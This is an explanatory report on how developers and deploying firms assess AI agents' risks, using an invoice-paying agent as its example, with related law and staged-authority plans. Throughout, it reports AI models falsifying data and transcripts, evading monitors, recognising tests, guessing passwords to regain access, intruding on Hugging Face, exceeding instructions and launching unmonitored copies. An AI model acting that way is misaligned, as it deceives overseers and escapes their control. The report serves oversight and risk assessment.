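Apollo Research tested Astra for three days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, suggests that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

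Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, are more encouraging. Anthropic reports that feedback from trial users broadly matched its tests before deployment. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, about the same rate as for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. In the most striking case, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing passwords. Anthropic had made its audits more realistic by using real sandboxes and its own code.

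It is unclear how much the tests contributed to this match. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than models Anthropic had already released, so someone who expected it to behave like Mythos 5 would also have been about right. Mythos Preview's behavior was much harder to predict because its capabilities had jumped.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Opus 5 assessment with its internal discussions. The comparison showed that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and Anthropic agreed to study this in future. The gap was significant because, in the same week that Anthropic published the assessment, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion by its cooperating agents.

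In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

Both companies now depend on closely monitored early use to find what their tests miss, but this may become less effective. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to. If later models continue this trend, a trial period with no detected incidents will be weaker evidence that none occurred.

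## Who knows enough to make the assessment, and who is required to?

An AI company that uses its own model can study both the model and the workplace. The invoice firm can study only the workplace, and the developer of the model behind its agent knows nothing about the firm's inbox or its bank limits. Either could assess the risk carefully and still miss something the other knows. Laws and official guidance place duties on both, but most of the binding duties apply to uses with higher stakes than paying invoices.

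### What each side knows

The developer knows how it trained the model, how the model behaved in tests and what has gone wrong for other customers. The firm knows its own systems, staff and suppliers, and how much money it can afford to lose.

Neither can calculate the expected loss alone. Suppose the developer's tests show that the model accepts 2% of forged invoices. If the firm receives 100 forgeries a year, and its checks and losses are the same as in the earlier examples, the expected loss is:

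> 100 forgeries × 0.02 accepted × 0.2 that pass the checks × $6,000 = $2,400 a year

The firm could say only that the loss would be between nothing and $120,000 if it didn't have the developer's figure, and the developer could not estimate the loss at all without the firm's figures. Another customer using the same model might receive 1,000 forgeries a year, have no checks and lose $20,000 to each forgery that succeeded, for an expected loss of $400,000 a year.

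The 2% figure also depends on the setting, because the wording of instructions and even the names of tools can change what a model does. So the two sides would have to exchange descriptions of the setting as well as numbers.

| Subject | What the firm needs from the developer | What the developer needs from the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices | How often the model accepted them, and with which instructions and tools | What its emails look like and how staff confirm new bank details |
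| Obstacles | What the model does when a tool fails or it lacks access | Which systems often fail and which records the agent cannot open |
| Long tasks | How long the tests ran | Whether the agent will work overnight with nobody watching |
| Incidents | What went wrong for other customers | Its own wrong payments and near misses |
| Changes | When the model changes, and which test results changed with it | When the agent gains a tool or a higher payment limit |

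Information about incidents is especially valuable because a single firm sees few of them. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 invoices would happen at this firm about once in ten years. A developer whose model paid invoices for 1,000 similar firms could learn of about 100 such failures a year if the firms reported them.

The developer needs those reports because it sees only part of what happens. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that when a company runs an agent on its own systems, the model's provider processes the data the agent sends to it. The developer might have a record of the agent deciding to pay a supplier, but not of the supplier phoning six weeks later to ask where the money is. Developers also may not study business data closely. For example, OpenAI's main forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour left out business customers.

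### What developers tell their customers

Developers publish much of what they know in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and known problems. The card for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long and includes separate tests of how the model responds to hidden instructions in coding, computer use and web browsing. Those results would give the invoice firm a rough idea of how the model might handle a fraudster's email.

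The card is less informative about any particular workplace. Anthropic says its alignment tests mostly examine the underlying model with a variety of instructions and software, rather than focusing on the company's own products. It found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million records from Claude Code, its coding tool, but warns that the rate may be higher in other kinds of use. An accounts office is very different from a software team, so the firm should not use that rate in its own calculation.

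Anthropic also urged the first outside users of Mythos Preview not to use it in settings where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It added that software that automatically approves or blocks an agent's actions would reduce the risk substantially but probably not eliminate it.

This advice makes good use of what each side knew. Anthropic knew the model was occasionally reckless, and each customer knew which of its own systems it could restore. The invoice firm could not have bought this model, because Anthropic restricted it to cybersecurity work by selected partners. But if a developer gave the firm the same warning, the firm would have to ask its bank whether a payment can be recalled. If not, a person should approve each payment. The weakness is that the customer decides which actions are hard to reverse, and a customer eager to use the model may count too few.

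OpenAI's guide for businesses gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment.

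The firm's spending limits would not prevent this mistake, and predicting it takes knowledge from both the developer and the firm. The developer may know that its model tends to remove obstacles without asking, but only the firm knows which employees may sign contracts.

OpenAI states that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. If the customer runs the agent, the customer manages the credentials, access controls and computing environment. If a provider runs the agent as a service, the provider takes on more of the responsibility for security and infrastructure. The customer still decides who can use the agent, which data it can reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. OpenAI advises customers to review an agent again whenever it gains new tools, data or autonomy, or moves to a new computing environment.

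The review should cover updates the customer did not ask for. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connection change data, and advises customers to block new actions until someone has reviewed them. If an update to the accounting software let the invoice agent edit bank details, the firm's earlier worst-case calculation could become wrong.

The division of responsibility is sensible, though it also suits a company that sells models. The guide contains no figures for how often OpenAI's models make mistakes like the subscription renewal. A customer can look in the system card, but the results there come from other settings. OpenAI suggests asking outside suppliers for their security audits and analyses of possible attacks. The invoice firm could reasonably ask OpenAI for the same documents.

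### When one company knows both sides

When a company deploys its own model internally, it has all the test results, access records and incident reports. Anthropic was monitoring its own staff's agents, so it could see that its model's attempts to get around restrictions were connected to missing credentials and broken tools. If the same attempts had been spread across a thousand customers, each might have seen one and taken it for a fluke.

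Even so, the people who make the decision may not have all the information. For example, OpenAI's staff had an early warning in May 2026, but the people who later led the response to the Hugging Face intrusion did not learn of its significance. A company needs a way to get such reports to whoever can stop the agent.

The company also has a stake in its own assessment. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview's potential benefits, especially in defending against cyberattacks, justified risks that seemed manageable. Anthropic stood to gain from many of those benefits, while outsiders would bear some of the risks. It also decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research set out in its safety policy, mainly because, in its own staff's experience, the model could not replace senior researchers. Anthropic calls this an informed judgement but concedes that it is "inherently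 difficult to make its basis legible".

Anthropic has published accounts of embarrassing incidents, which is some evidence that a developer can assess itself candidly. But outsiders know about those incidents only because the company chose to disclose them. A less candid developer could write an equally long report, and readers would have trouble telling the two apart without an outside assessor such as METR.

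### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to "providers" and "deployers". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes the legal definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. That could be a software company that builds an invoice agent on another company's model. If the invoice firm assembles its own agent, it could be both provider and deployer.

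The duties on risk assessment apply only to high-risk systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that pays business suppliers probably belongs to neither group.

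The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, less than a week before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for systems in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A system put on the market before the start date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A customer who only raises an agent's payment limit has probably not changed its design.

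The European Commission's *Article 9* makes the provider responsible for managing risk throughout a system's life. The provider must test the system before selling it or putting it into service, using measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The tests may include trials in real-world conditions. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse and the "presumable context" of use, but it does not have to inspect each customer's workplace.

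Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a firm's loss of its own $3 million would not normally count. It is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a customer leaves an agent unsupervised for two weeks, the provider can warn against this but cannot supply a reviewer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents to the provider immediately, which would give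 providers some of the information they now lack.

Article 26 does not require a general risk assessment before use. The provider's instructions can partly fill this gap. If they included a rule against letting the agent pay a new account without approval, a deployer of a high-risk system would have a legal duty to follow it. For an ordinary invoice agent, the rule would be binding only through the contract.

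Article 27 does require some deployers to assess the specific setting before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system, and how long and how often they will use it
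- the people it is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer must update this description if any part of it changes. Removing an approval step would require an update because it changes the oversight. A new tool would require one only if it affected something in the description, such as the possible harms. Deployers can reuse earlier assessments in similar cases, and the 2026 amendment lets them refer to existing data protection assessments. Reuse saves work, but the earlier assessment could come from an office where the agent had far less access.

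*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may demand more from public bodies. By contrast, the Act's duties on providers are the same across the EU. If this reading is correct, a country could require a closer look at public agencies' workplaces without a change in EU law.

### A duty to share failures, with a way out

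The EU addresses the split in knowledge most directly in its 2026 amendment. If the invoice firm repurposes its agent to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The amendment spells out that the original provider must then give the firm technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider that fails to do so can be fined.

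But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider could do this with a sentence in its terms, and the firm would then have a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them. This exception may discourage reckless reuse, but it also lets providers avoid sharing what they know.

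A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. This rule is more useful to a software company that plans a high-risk product from the start. Neither rule helps the firm while its agent only pays invoices. As an ordinary EU deployer, the firm's only relevant duty would be to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and the staff would not have to reach any particular level of knowledge.

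### Rules for the largest developers

The EU also has rules for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. The European Commission notes that its safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies.

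Under that chapter, a developer makes a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and repeats it in certain circumstances. It also runs lighter tests at predefined trigger points, such as when the model reaches a new stage of development or gains new users or affordances. The assessment should take account of the software that others may build the model into, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee it. Samwald and colleagues encourage developers to make agreements with licensees and companies that build on their models to share risk information, with protection for sensitive details.

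Tools and surroundings therefore matter under the code. But it concerns "systemic" risks to society at large, such as major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and a wrong payment by one firm's agent is far too small to count as one.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, describes closer cooperation between developers and customers. If a model could sabotage safety-critical work, its developer would work with customers in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure or the military, before releasing the model. Together they might design controls and try to defeat them. Such an assessment would combine both kinds of knowledge, but a developer could offer it to only a few customers, and a firm that pays 40 invoices a day would not be among them.

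California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deals more directly with internal deployment. Its strictest duties apply to developers that make very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

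The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Theft by an unsupervised model can qualify, but only if the loss is more than 300 times the balance of the invoice firm's account.

Customers benefit mainly from the reports that developers must publish when they release a new or substantially modified model. These reports give the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require developers to examine customers' workplaces. It also does not explicitly require a new assessment when an existing model gets new tools inside the company, although a developer could include this in its own framework.

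The summaries on internal use go to the state confidentially and are exempt from its public records law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the AI policy group ARI, credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough. A developer that expects enforcement also has a reason to make its commitments vague. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so it should deter lying more than wishful thinking.

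### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI comes closest to what the invoice firm needs, but it is non-binding guidance. It recommends that organisations consider facts about the particular workplace before deployment, such as what an agent can access and whether its actions can be reversed, so a change in tools or authority changes the assessment. The framework also applies to small losses, which the EU code and SB 53 leave out.

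In the United States, NIST has less to offer deployers so far. Its current work includes an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has summarised responses to a request for information about agent security. OpenAI lists both among efforts to adapt existing security practice to agents, but neither requires anyone to assess an agent.

| Rule or guidance | Who assesses | When | Does the specific workplace count? | Does new access require a new assessment? |
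|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Before sale or first use, then regularly | Only as a presumed context | Not expressly, though regular reviews may cover it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No general assessment, but the deployer monitors | During use | Yes | No, but the deployer must stop if a serious risk appears |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use | Yes | Yes, if it changes part of the description |
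| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models that sign it | Before sale, with lighter tests throughout | As far as the developer can foresee it | New affordances can trigger lighter tests |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Around each release, with regular summaries on internal use | Only the developer's own | Not expressly |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation that deploys the agent | Before deployment | Yes | In effect, since access is part of the assessment |
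| NIST's work on agents | Nobody yet | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Should the duty fall on the developer or the deployer?

A strong argument for putting the duty on developers is that it would avoid duplicated work. If a good test needs 300 forged invoices and each takes ten minutes to write, one firm would spend 50 hours on them, and a thousand firms working separately would spend 50,000. A developer could write one set for all of them. It also has specialists and can examine the model's internals in ways that no customer can.

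Small firms would struggle most with a duty to test. SB 53 exempts developers below its size thresholds, and the EU lets smaller providers submit simplified technical documents. But a small firm can give an agent a great deal of power. A two-person payroll company whose agent can pay 5,000 people may need a closer assessment than a large company whose agent only drafts letters. A duty based on the agent's authority would be better, with more help for small firms that cannot afford the work.

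The argument for making deployers responsible for the assessment is that they control the workplace. The invoice firm chooses the payment limit, hires the reviewer and knows when either changes. A developer that had to approve every customer's workplace would have to investigate thousands of offices or forbid everything it had not foreseen. Customers who believed the developer had assessed their workplaces might also stop checking for themselves.

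Both sides also have reasons to report low risk. The developer wants to sell the model, and the manager who proposed buying the agent wants the project to go ahead. The firm's owners have more reason to want an accurate estimate when their own money is at risk, because they will lose money if the estimate is too optimistic. That incentive weakens when someone else suffers the harm, such as a supplier whose bank details leak. The law therefore has good reason to concentrate on deployers whose agents could hurt outsiders, as Article 27 does, and to leave firms more freedom to risk their own money.

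The developer and the firm are unlikely to share everything they know with each other, because some of it is confidential. A detailed list of the model's weaknesses would help fraudsters, and so would a description of how the firm checks new bank accounts. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe and justify the removal, but a customer may need those details.

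Sharing tests would avoid much of this problem. The developer could supply the 300 forgeries and a program to score the results, and the firm could run the test in its own sandbox with its own instructions and tools. The firm could do this without revealing its controls or being told how the developer trained the model. The developer would need to keep the forgeries out of the model's training and replace them regularly, or the agent might pass because it had seen them before.

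The most workable arrangement makes developers and deployers each responsible for what they can find out and change. Developers should have to publish failure rates along with the conditions that produced them, supply tests, and pass on reports of incidents. Deployers should have to examine the agent's access, the checks on its work and the losses it could cause, and repeat this whenever they expand its authority. The EU will require parts of this for high-risk systems from December 2027, but no rule described here requires it for the invoice agent.

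Until that changes, the firm can ask for the information in its contract, although a small customer may have little power to insist. If the developer will not say how often its model accepts forged invoices, the firm should not assume the rate is low. It could plan as if the agent will accept all of them, which raises the expected loss from $2,400 to $120,000 a year. It could then give the agent only as much authority as it could justify with that expected loss.

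## How much authority should an agent get when the prediction is incomplete?

Whoever decides on an agent's authority will have a list of what it can reach, some test results, perhaps a simulation, and whatever the developer is willing to share. This evidence has gaps, and it doesn't combine into a single reliable number. The organisation can still make the decision if it considers each way the agent could cause harm separately, and starts by giving the agent so little authority that the organisation can tolerate being wrong.

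### Anthropic's method in April 2026

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview is a detailed public example of how to turn mixed evidence into a judgement. Anthropic asked whether the model would attempt something harmful and, separately, whether an attempt would succeed. It was concerned with indirect harm. For example, an agent inside the company might corrupt safety research and so make a later catastrophe involving more powerful AI much more likely.

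Anthropic first judged whether Mythos Preview would attempt harm from its experience with earlier models, which had shown no sign of consistently pursuing harmful goals. It gave this experience less weight than in previous assessments because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability. It also considered evidence from the model's training, behavioural tests and trial use by staff, and found no hidden harmful goal.

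Such a clean result could mean that the model has no harmful goal, that it hid one, or that the tests never triggered one. Anthropic thought hiding was unlikely because the model did not seem good enough at keeping secrets to hide a goal across so many different tests. It could not fully rule out an untriggered goal, since no assessment covers every situation. The trial use reduced this doubt, because real work probably included opportunities for every kind of harm on the company's list. But staff might later use the model in a new way, for example with new software around it, and trigger behaviour nobody had seen. Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the listed harms.

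Whether an attempt would succeed depended partly on whether anyone could undo the damage. Anthropic expected that software reviewing an agent's actions afterwards would catch flagrant misconduct in most cases, but considered it unsuitable for irreversible actions. At the invoice firm, a review at five o'clock can prevent a wrong payment the next day, but it is too late to stop one made that morning.

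Anthropic then applied both judgements to its six pathways to serious harm and graded each reason for reassurance as weak or moderate. The table shows three of the pathways.

| Pathway | Reasons to expect no attempt | Reasons to expect an attempt to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planting backdoors in the company's code | No sign of a goal that would lead to it (moderate) | Monitoring and code review (moderate), other security tools (moderate) |
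| Poisoning the training data of future models | No sign of a goal that would lead to it (moderate) | Data review and monitoring (weak), better safeguards in future (weak) |
| Starting a lasting, unmonitored copy of itself inside the company | No sign of a goal that would lead to it (weak), no sign that it would use the copy for harm (moderate) | Monitoring (weak), staff noticing the use of scarce computer chips (weak) |

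The grades show what each conclusion depends on. Anthropic has several decent defences against backdoors, but for poisoned training data it relies mostly on the model not trying to poison it. The argument that the model won't start an unmonitored copy of itself is the weakest, because the model sometimes takes reckless shortcuts and might start a copy just to get around a limit on its permissions.

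Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". No formula connects the grades to this rating, so another assessor could accept every grade and still choose a different rating. Anthropic did not publish the rating until six weeks after it opened the model to wide internal use, by which time it had already granted most of the access being assessed. The rating relied partly on evidence from staff who were already using the model.

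Another difficulty is that several reasons for reassurance can fail together. Suppose the invoice firm has three checks on payments, each of which misses one wrong payment in five. If they fail independently, a wrong payment gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. But suppose the same clerk operates all three and is away on 5% of days, when nobody does the checks. The share that gets through is then:

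> 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

That is seven times as many wrong payments, even though each check works as well as before whenever the clerk is in.

### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its August report set out the case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims. Misalignment roughly means that a model acts unethically or against its developer's intentions, rather than making an honest mistake. The report also added two pathways outside the company, in which a model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

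The new version separates misalignment that Anthropic already knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It divides the unknown kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear in many situations and so should show up in tests, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which might appear only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely but is less confident about the context-dependent kind.

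Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are not good at hiding misconduct. If they were, the lack of evidence for hidden goals would be far less reassuring, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice even misconduct that a model did not hide. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only later, in a search prompted by events at OpenAI. Those were tests and not ordinary internal work, but the objection is strong because the whole case depends on the premise that Anthropic would have noticed misconduct.

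Anthropic's claims taken together would have supported another risk rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. This seems the right response to doubt about one's own method. A deployer with similar doubts can grant an agent less authority than the best estimate of its risk would justify.

Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders check its reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI will speed up AI research, drew on much wider access to private data. Its reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk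 was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So assessors can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a limit set in advance has been reached. A firm should word the conditions for its own agent so that two people looking at the same records would agree on whether they have been met.

### METR's assessment of four companies

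METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR investigated whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

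METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means covers what harmful actions the agents could carry out, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether attempts could succeed despite the safeguards. Anthropic's question about attempts corresponds to motive, and its question about success combines means and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. To finish hard tasks, or appear to have finished them, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of misbehaviour and contrived demonstrations, and relied more on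 incidents from real use and on cheating by agents in its own tests.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. This fits Anthropic's April grades fairly well, since Anthropic's case was weakest for the unmonitored copy pathway.

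The companies could not veto the report, but METR discloses several limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced some of these choices.

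These pressures all push towards a milder report. This makes the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible more credible than if it had come from a critic with something to gain. The reassuring finding about large ones deserves slightly more caution.

METR intends to repeat the exercise on a schedule, instead of assessing each model when it goes on sale, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. A schedule can cover models that aren't released publicly, such as the one in Anthropic's August report, which the company intends to use only internally. But a schedule can also leave long gaps. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between METR's first round and the planned second one. An organisation needs both regular reviews and extra ones when something important changes.

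### Considering the invoice agent's possible harms one by one

The invoice firm can use the same approach on a smaller scale. It lists the ways its agent could cause a loss, considers whether the agent would try each one and whether it would succeed, then decides how much authority to give the agent in each case.

| Possible loss | Would the agent attempt it? | Would it succeed? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
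| Paying a forged invoice to a new account | Sometimes, because fraudsters will keep trying | No, if the bank pays only accounts on a list the agent cannot edit | The agent may pay listed accounts only |
| Paying twice after the bank's page fails | Quite possibly | Yes, unless the bank rejects duplicates | No payments until staff have tested this |
| Emailing the supplier list to a stranger | Probably not, but the firm has tested few such requests | Yes, if the agent can email anyone | Email to approved addresses only |
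| Agreeing to a contract | Possibly, to remove an obstacle | Yes, if a supplier accepts its email as agreement | A person approves anything that commits the firm |

The firm should be most willing to grant authority where an attempt would fail whatever the agent does, as with the bank's list of accounts. If an attempt would succeed and the firm has little evidence about how the agent behaves, a person should approve the action or the agent should not be able to take it.

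### Authority in steps

This still leaves ordinary payments to listed suppliers, where the agent can misread an amount or pay for goods that never arrived. The firm has some evidence that these errors will be rare, but not enough to give the agent full authority. It can start by giving the agent a little authority, watch what happens and then give it more.

This is the apprentice approach from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. Tests often measure capability, which is whether an agent can succeed under given conditions. In many jobs it matters more that the agent is reliable, succeeding consistently over many attempts. An employer learns how reliable an agent is by watching it do a lot of work.

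The comparison with an apprentice has a limit, as the Gradient Institute researchers acknowledge, because nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable. An apprentice who steals can lose a job and a reputation, and may behave well partly for that reason. The firm therefore has to name a person at each stage who will answer for the agent's work and has the power to stop it.

The invoice firm could use four stages. The figures are invented, and the firm's systems or its bank would enforce each limit.

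| Stage | What the agent can do | Limit | Largest direct loss | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Recommend paying, holding or rejecting invoices, using copies that staff export each morning | No login to any system and no way to send messages | None | 20 working days |
| Read-only access | Look things up in the live inbox and supplier records, and continue to make proposals | 40 supplier records a day, with no power to change or send anything | No money, but the details of 40 suppliers a day | 20 working days |
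| Small reversible actions | Schedule payments below $1,000 to listed accounts, which staff can cancel until the next working day | $5,000 a day | $5,000 for each day's payments that nobody checks | 50 working days |
| Wider authority | Pay invoices below $10,000 to listed accounts | $100,000 a day, with a review every working day | $100,000 | Until something changes |

The estimate of the largest possible loss comes from the earlier worst-case calculation, so it depends on reviewers recognising wrong payments but not on how well the agent behaved at the previous stage.

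### How much does a month of proposals reveal?

In 20 working days the agent would make proposals for 800 invoices. If none were wrong, the upper limit on its error rate would be 3/800 by the rule of three, or a little under 0.4%. With full authority over 10,000 invoices a year, an agent at that limit would attempt about 38 wrong payments. With the same checks and losses as in the earlier examples, the firm would lose about $45,000 a year.

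That uncertainty is too great for wider authority but acceptable for small payments. Suppose the agent schedules ten payments a day, or 2,500 a year, each below $1,000. At the same error rate, about nine a year would be wrong. Even if staff cancelled none of them, the firm would lose less than $10,000.

The value of the authority determines how much more evidence the firm needs. Suppose a person takes two minutes to approve each proposal, or 80 minutes a day, while reviewing the agent's completed payments would take only 20 minutes. Wider authority saves an hour a day. At $40 an hour and 250 working days, this is worth $10,000 a year. If the person approving each payment would have caught every mistake, the authority pays for itself only when:

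> error rate × 10,000 invoices × 0.2 that pass the checks × $6,000 < $10,000

The error rate would have to be below about one in 1,200. By the rule of three, the firm would need 3,600 cases without a mistake to be reasonably sure of this, which would take 90 working days. The first three stages in the table add up to 90 days. The agent should keep making proposals for the invoices it is not yet allowed to pay, so that all 40 cases a day count toward the 3,600.

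These numbers are reliable only if someone would have noticed a mistake. A clerk who sees the agent's recommendation first may simply agree with it. If the clerk catches only two in five wrong proposals, 800 apparently clean cases put the upper limit at about 0.9% instead of 0.4%. For at least some invoices, the clerk should decide before seeing the agent's recommendation.

The firm should also avoid repeating the trial until the agent passes. An agent with an error rate of 0.375% has about a 5% chance of completing a month without a mistake. If the firm edits the instructions and starts again after every mistake, the same agent has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, even if none of the edits help. The firm should keep old mistakes in the count unless someone can show that a change fixed the cause.

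Even a month without errors is weak evidence that the agent can handle fraud, because the 800 cases might include only about eight forgeries. The firm needs to run its separate test with 300 forgeries before the agent makes any payment.

### Conditions for moving up and stopping

The firm should write down its conditions before the trial begins, while nobody has a stake in passing a particular result. Cuneo and colleagues recommend specifying what each test should demonstrate, how, on which cases and versions, with what result, and how to treat uncertainty. They also record the authority an organisation hopes to grant separately from the authority it has granted, which makes it harder for people to treat a plan as permission without a decision.

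Before it grants wider authority, the firm might require all of the following:

- 3,600 cases without a wrong payment or proposal, including about 500 payments the agent scheduled itself
- a perfect result on the 300 forgeries
- reviewers who caught at least nine in ten of the errors that a manager deliberately planted
- a successful drill in which staff cut off the agent's access while it was working
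- a signature from the manager who will answer for its payments

The evidence should come from the bank's records wherever possible. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of what happened. This distinction matters because some of OpenAI's agents have falsified their own transcripts.

An honest mistake, such as a misread amount, might send the agent back one stage. The firm should stop the agent at once for events such as an attempt to get around a refused payment, a false report of its work, or an unauthorized change to records, even if no money is lost. An agent that gets around one limit may also get around the limits that keep the next loss small, and false reports make the evidence for every later decision less reliable. The firm should also pause the agent whenever no reviewer is available.

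### Reassessment after a change

Anthropic expects to redo its analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change its conclusion. It says a model's alignment is very sensitive to the details of its final training, so findings about one version may not apply to a similar one. This is another way an agent differs from an apprentice, whose character does not change suddenly.

Repeating everything after every change would be wasteful. Cuneo and colleagues suggest new evaluations that correspond to the change, and would rely on earlier results only where their conditions still hold. For the invoice firm, this might mean:

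| Change | What remains valid | What to redo | Authority in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The list of access and the worst-case loss | All evidence about behaviour | Proposals only for the new version |
| New tool or permission | Some evidence about existing tasks | The list of access, the worst-case loss and tests that use the new tool | Existing authority, with the new tool blocked |
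| New duty, such as refunds | Evidence about invoices | Tests and a trial for refunds | Proposals only for refunds |
| Less frequent review | Most evidence about behaviour | The worst-case loss | A lower daily limit from the same day |

New model versions are the most disruptive change. If the developer replaces the model every 40 working days and the firm goes back to 20 days of proposals each time, the agent will spend half the year without authority to pay anything. The firm would do better to let the old version keep paying while the new one makes proposals for the same invoices, and to switch once the new version has passed. This requires the developer to keep the old version available, which the firm should ask for in its contract.

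The firm also needs a regular review, perhaps every six months, because some changes happen without a decision. Fraudsters try new methods, a colleague gives the agent's login access to another folder, and the balance in the account grows.

### The first stage can already carry real access

One objection to staged access is that it is circular, because someone has to judge that the first stage is safe before the agent has done anything. Several AI companies misjudged this when agents reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be closed. Even an agent that only makes proposals may read confidential emails, and its developer may process whatever it reads.

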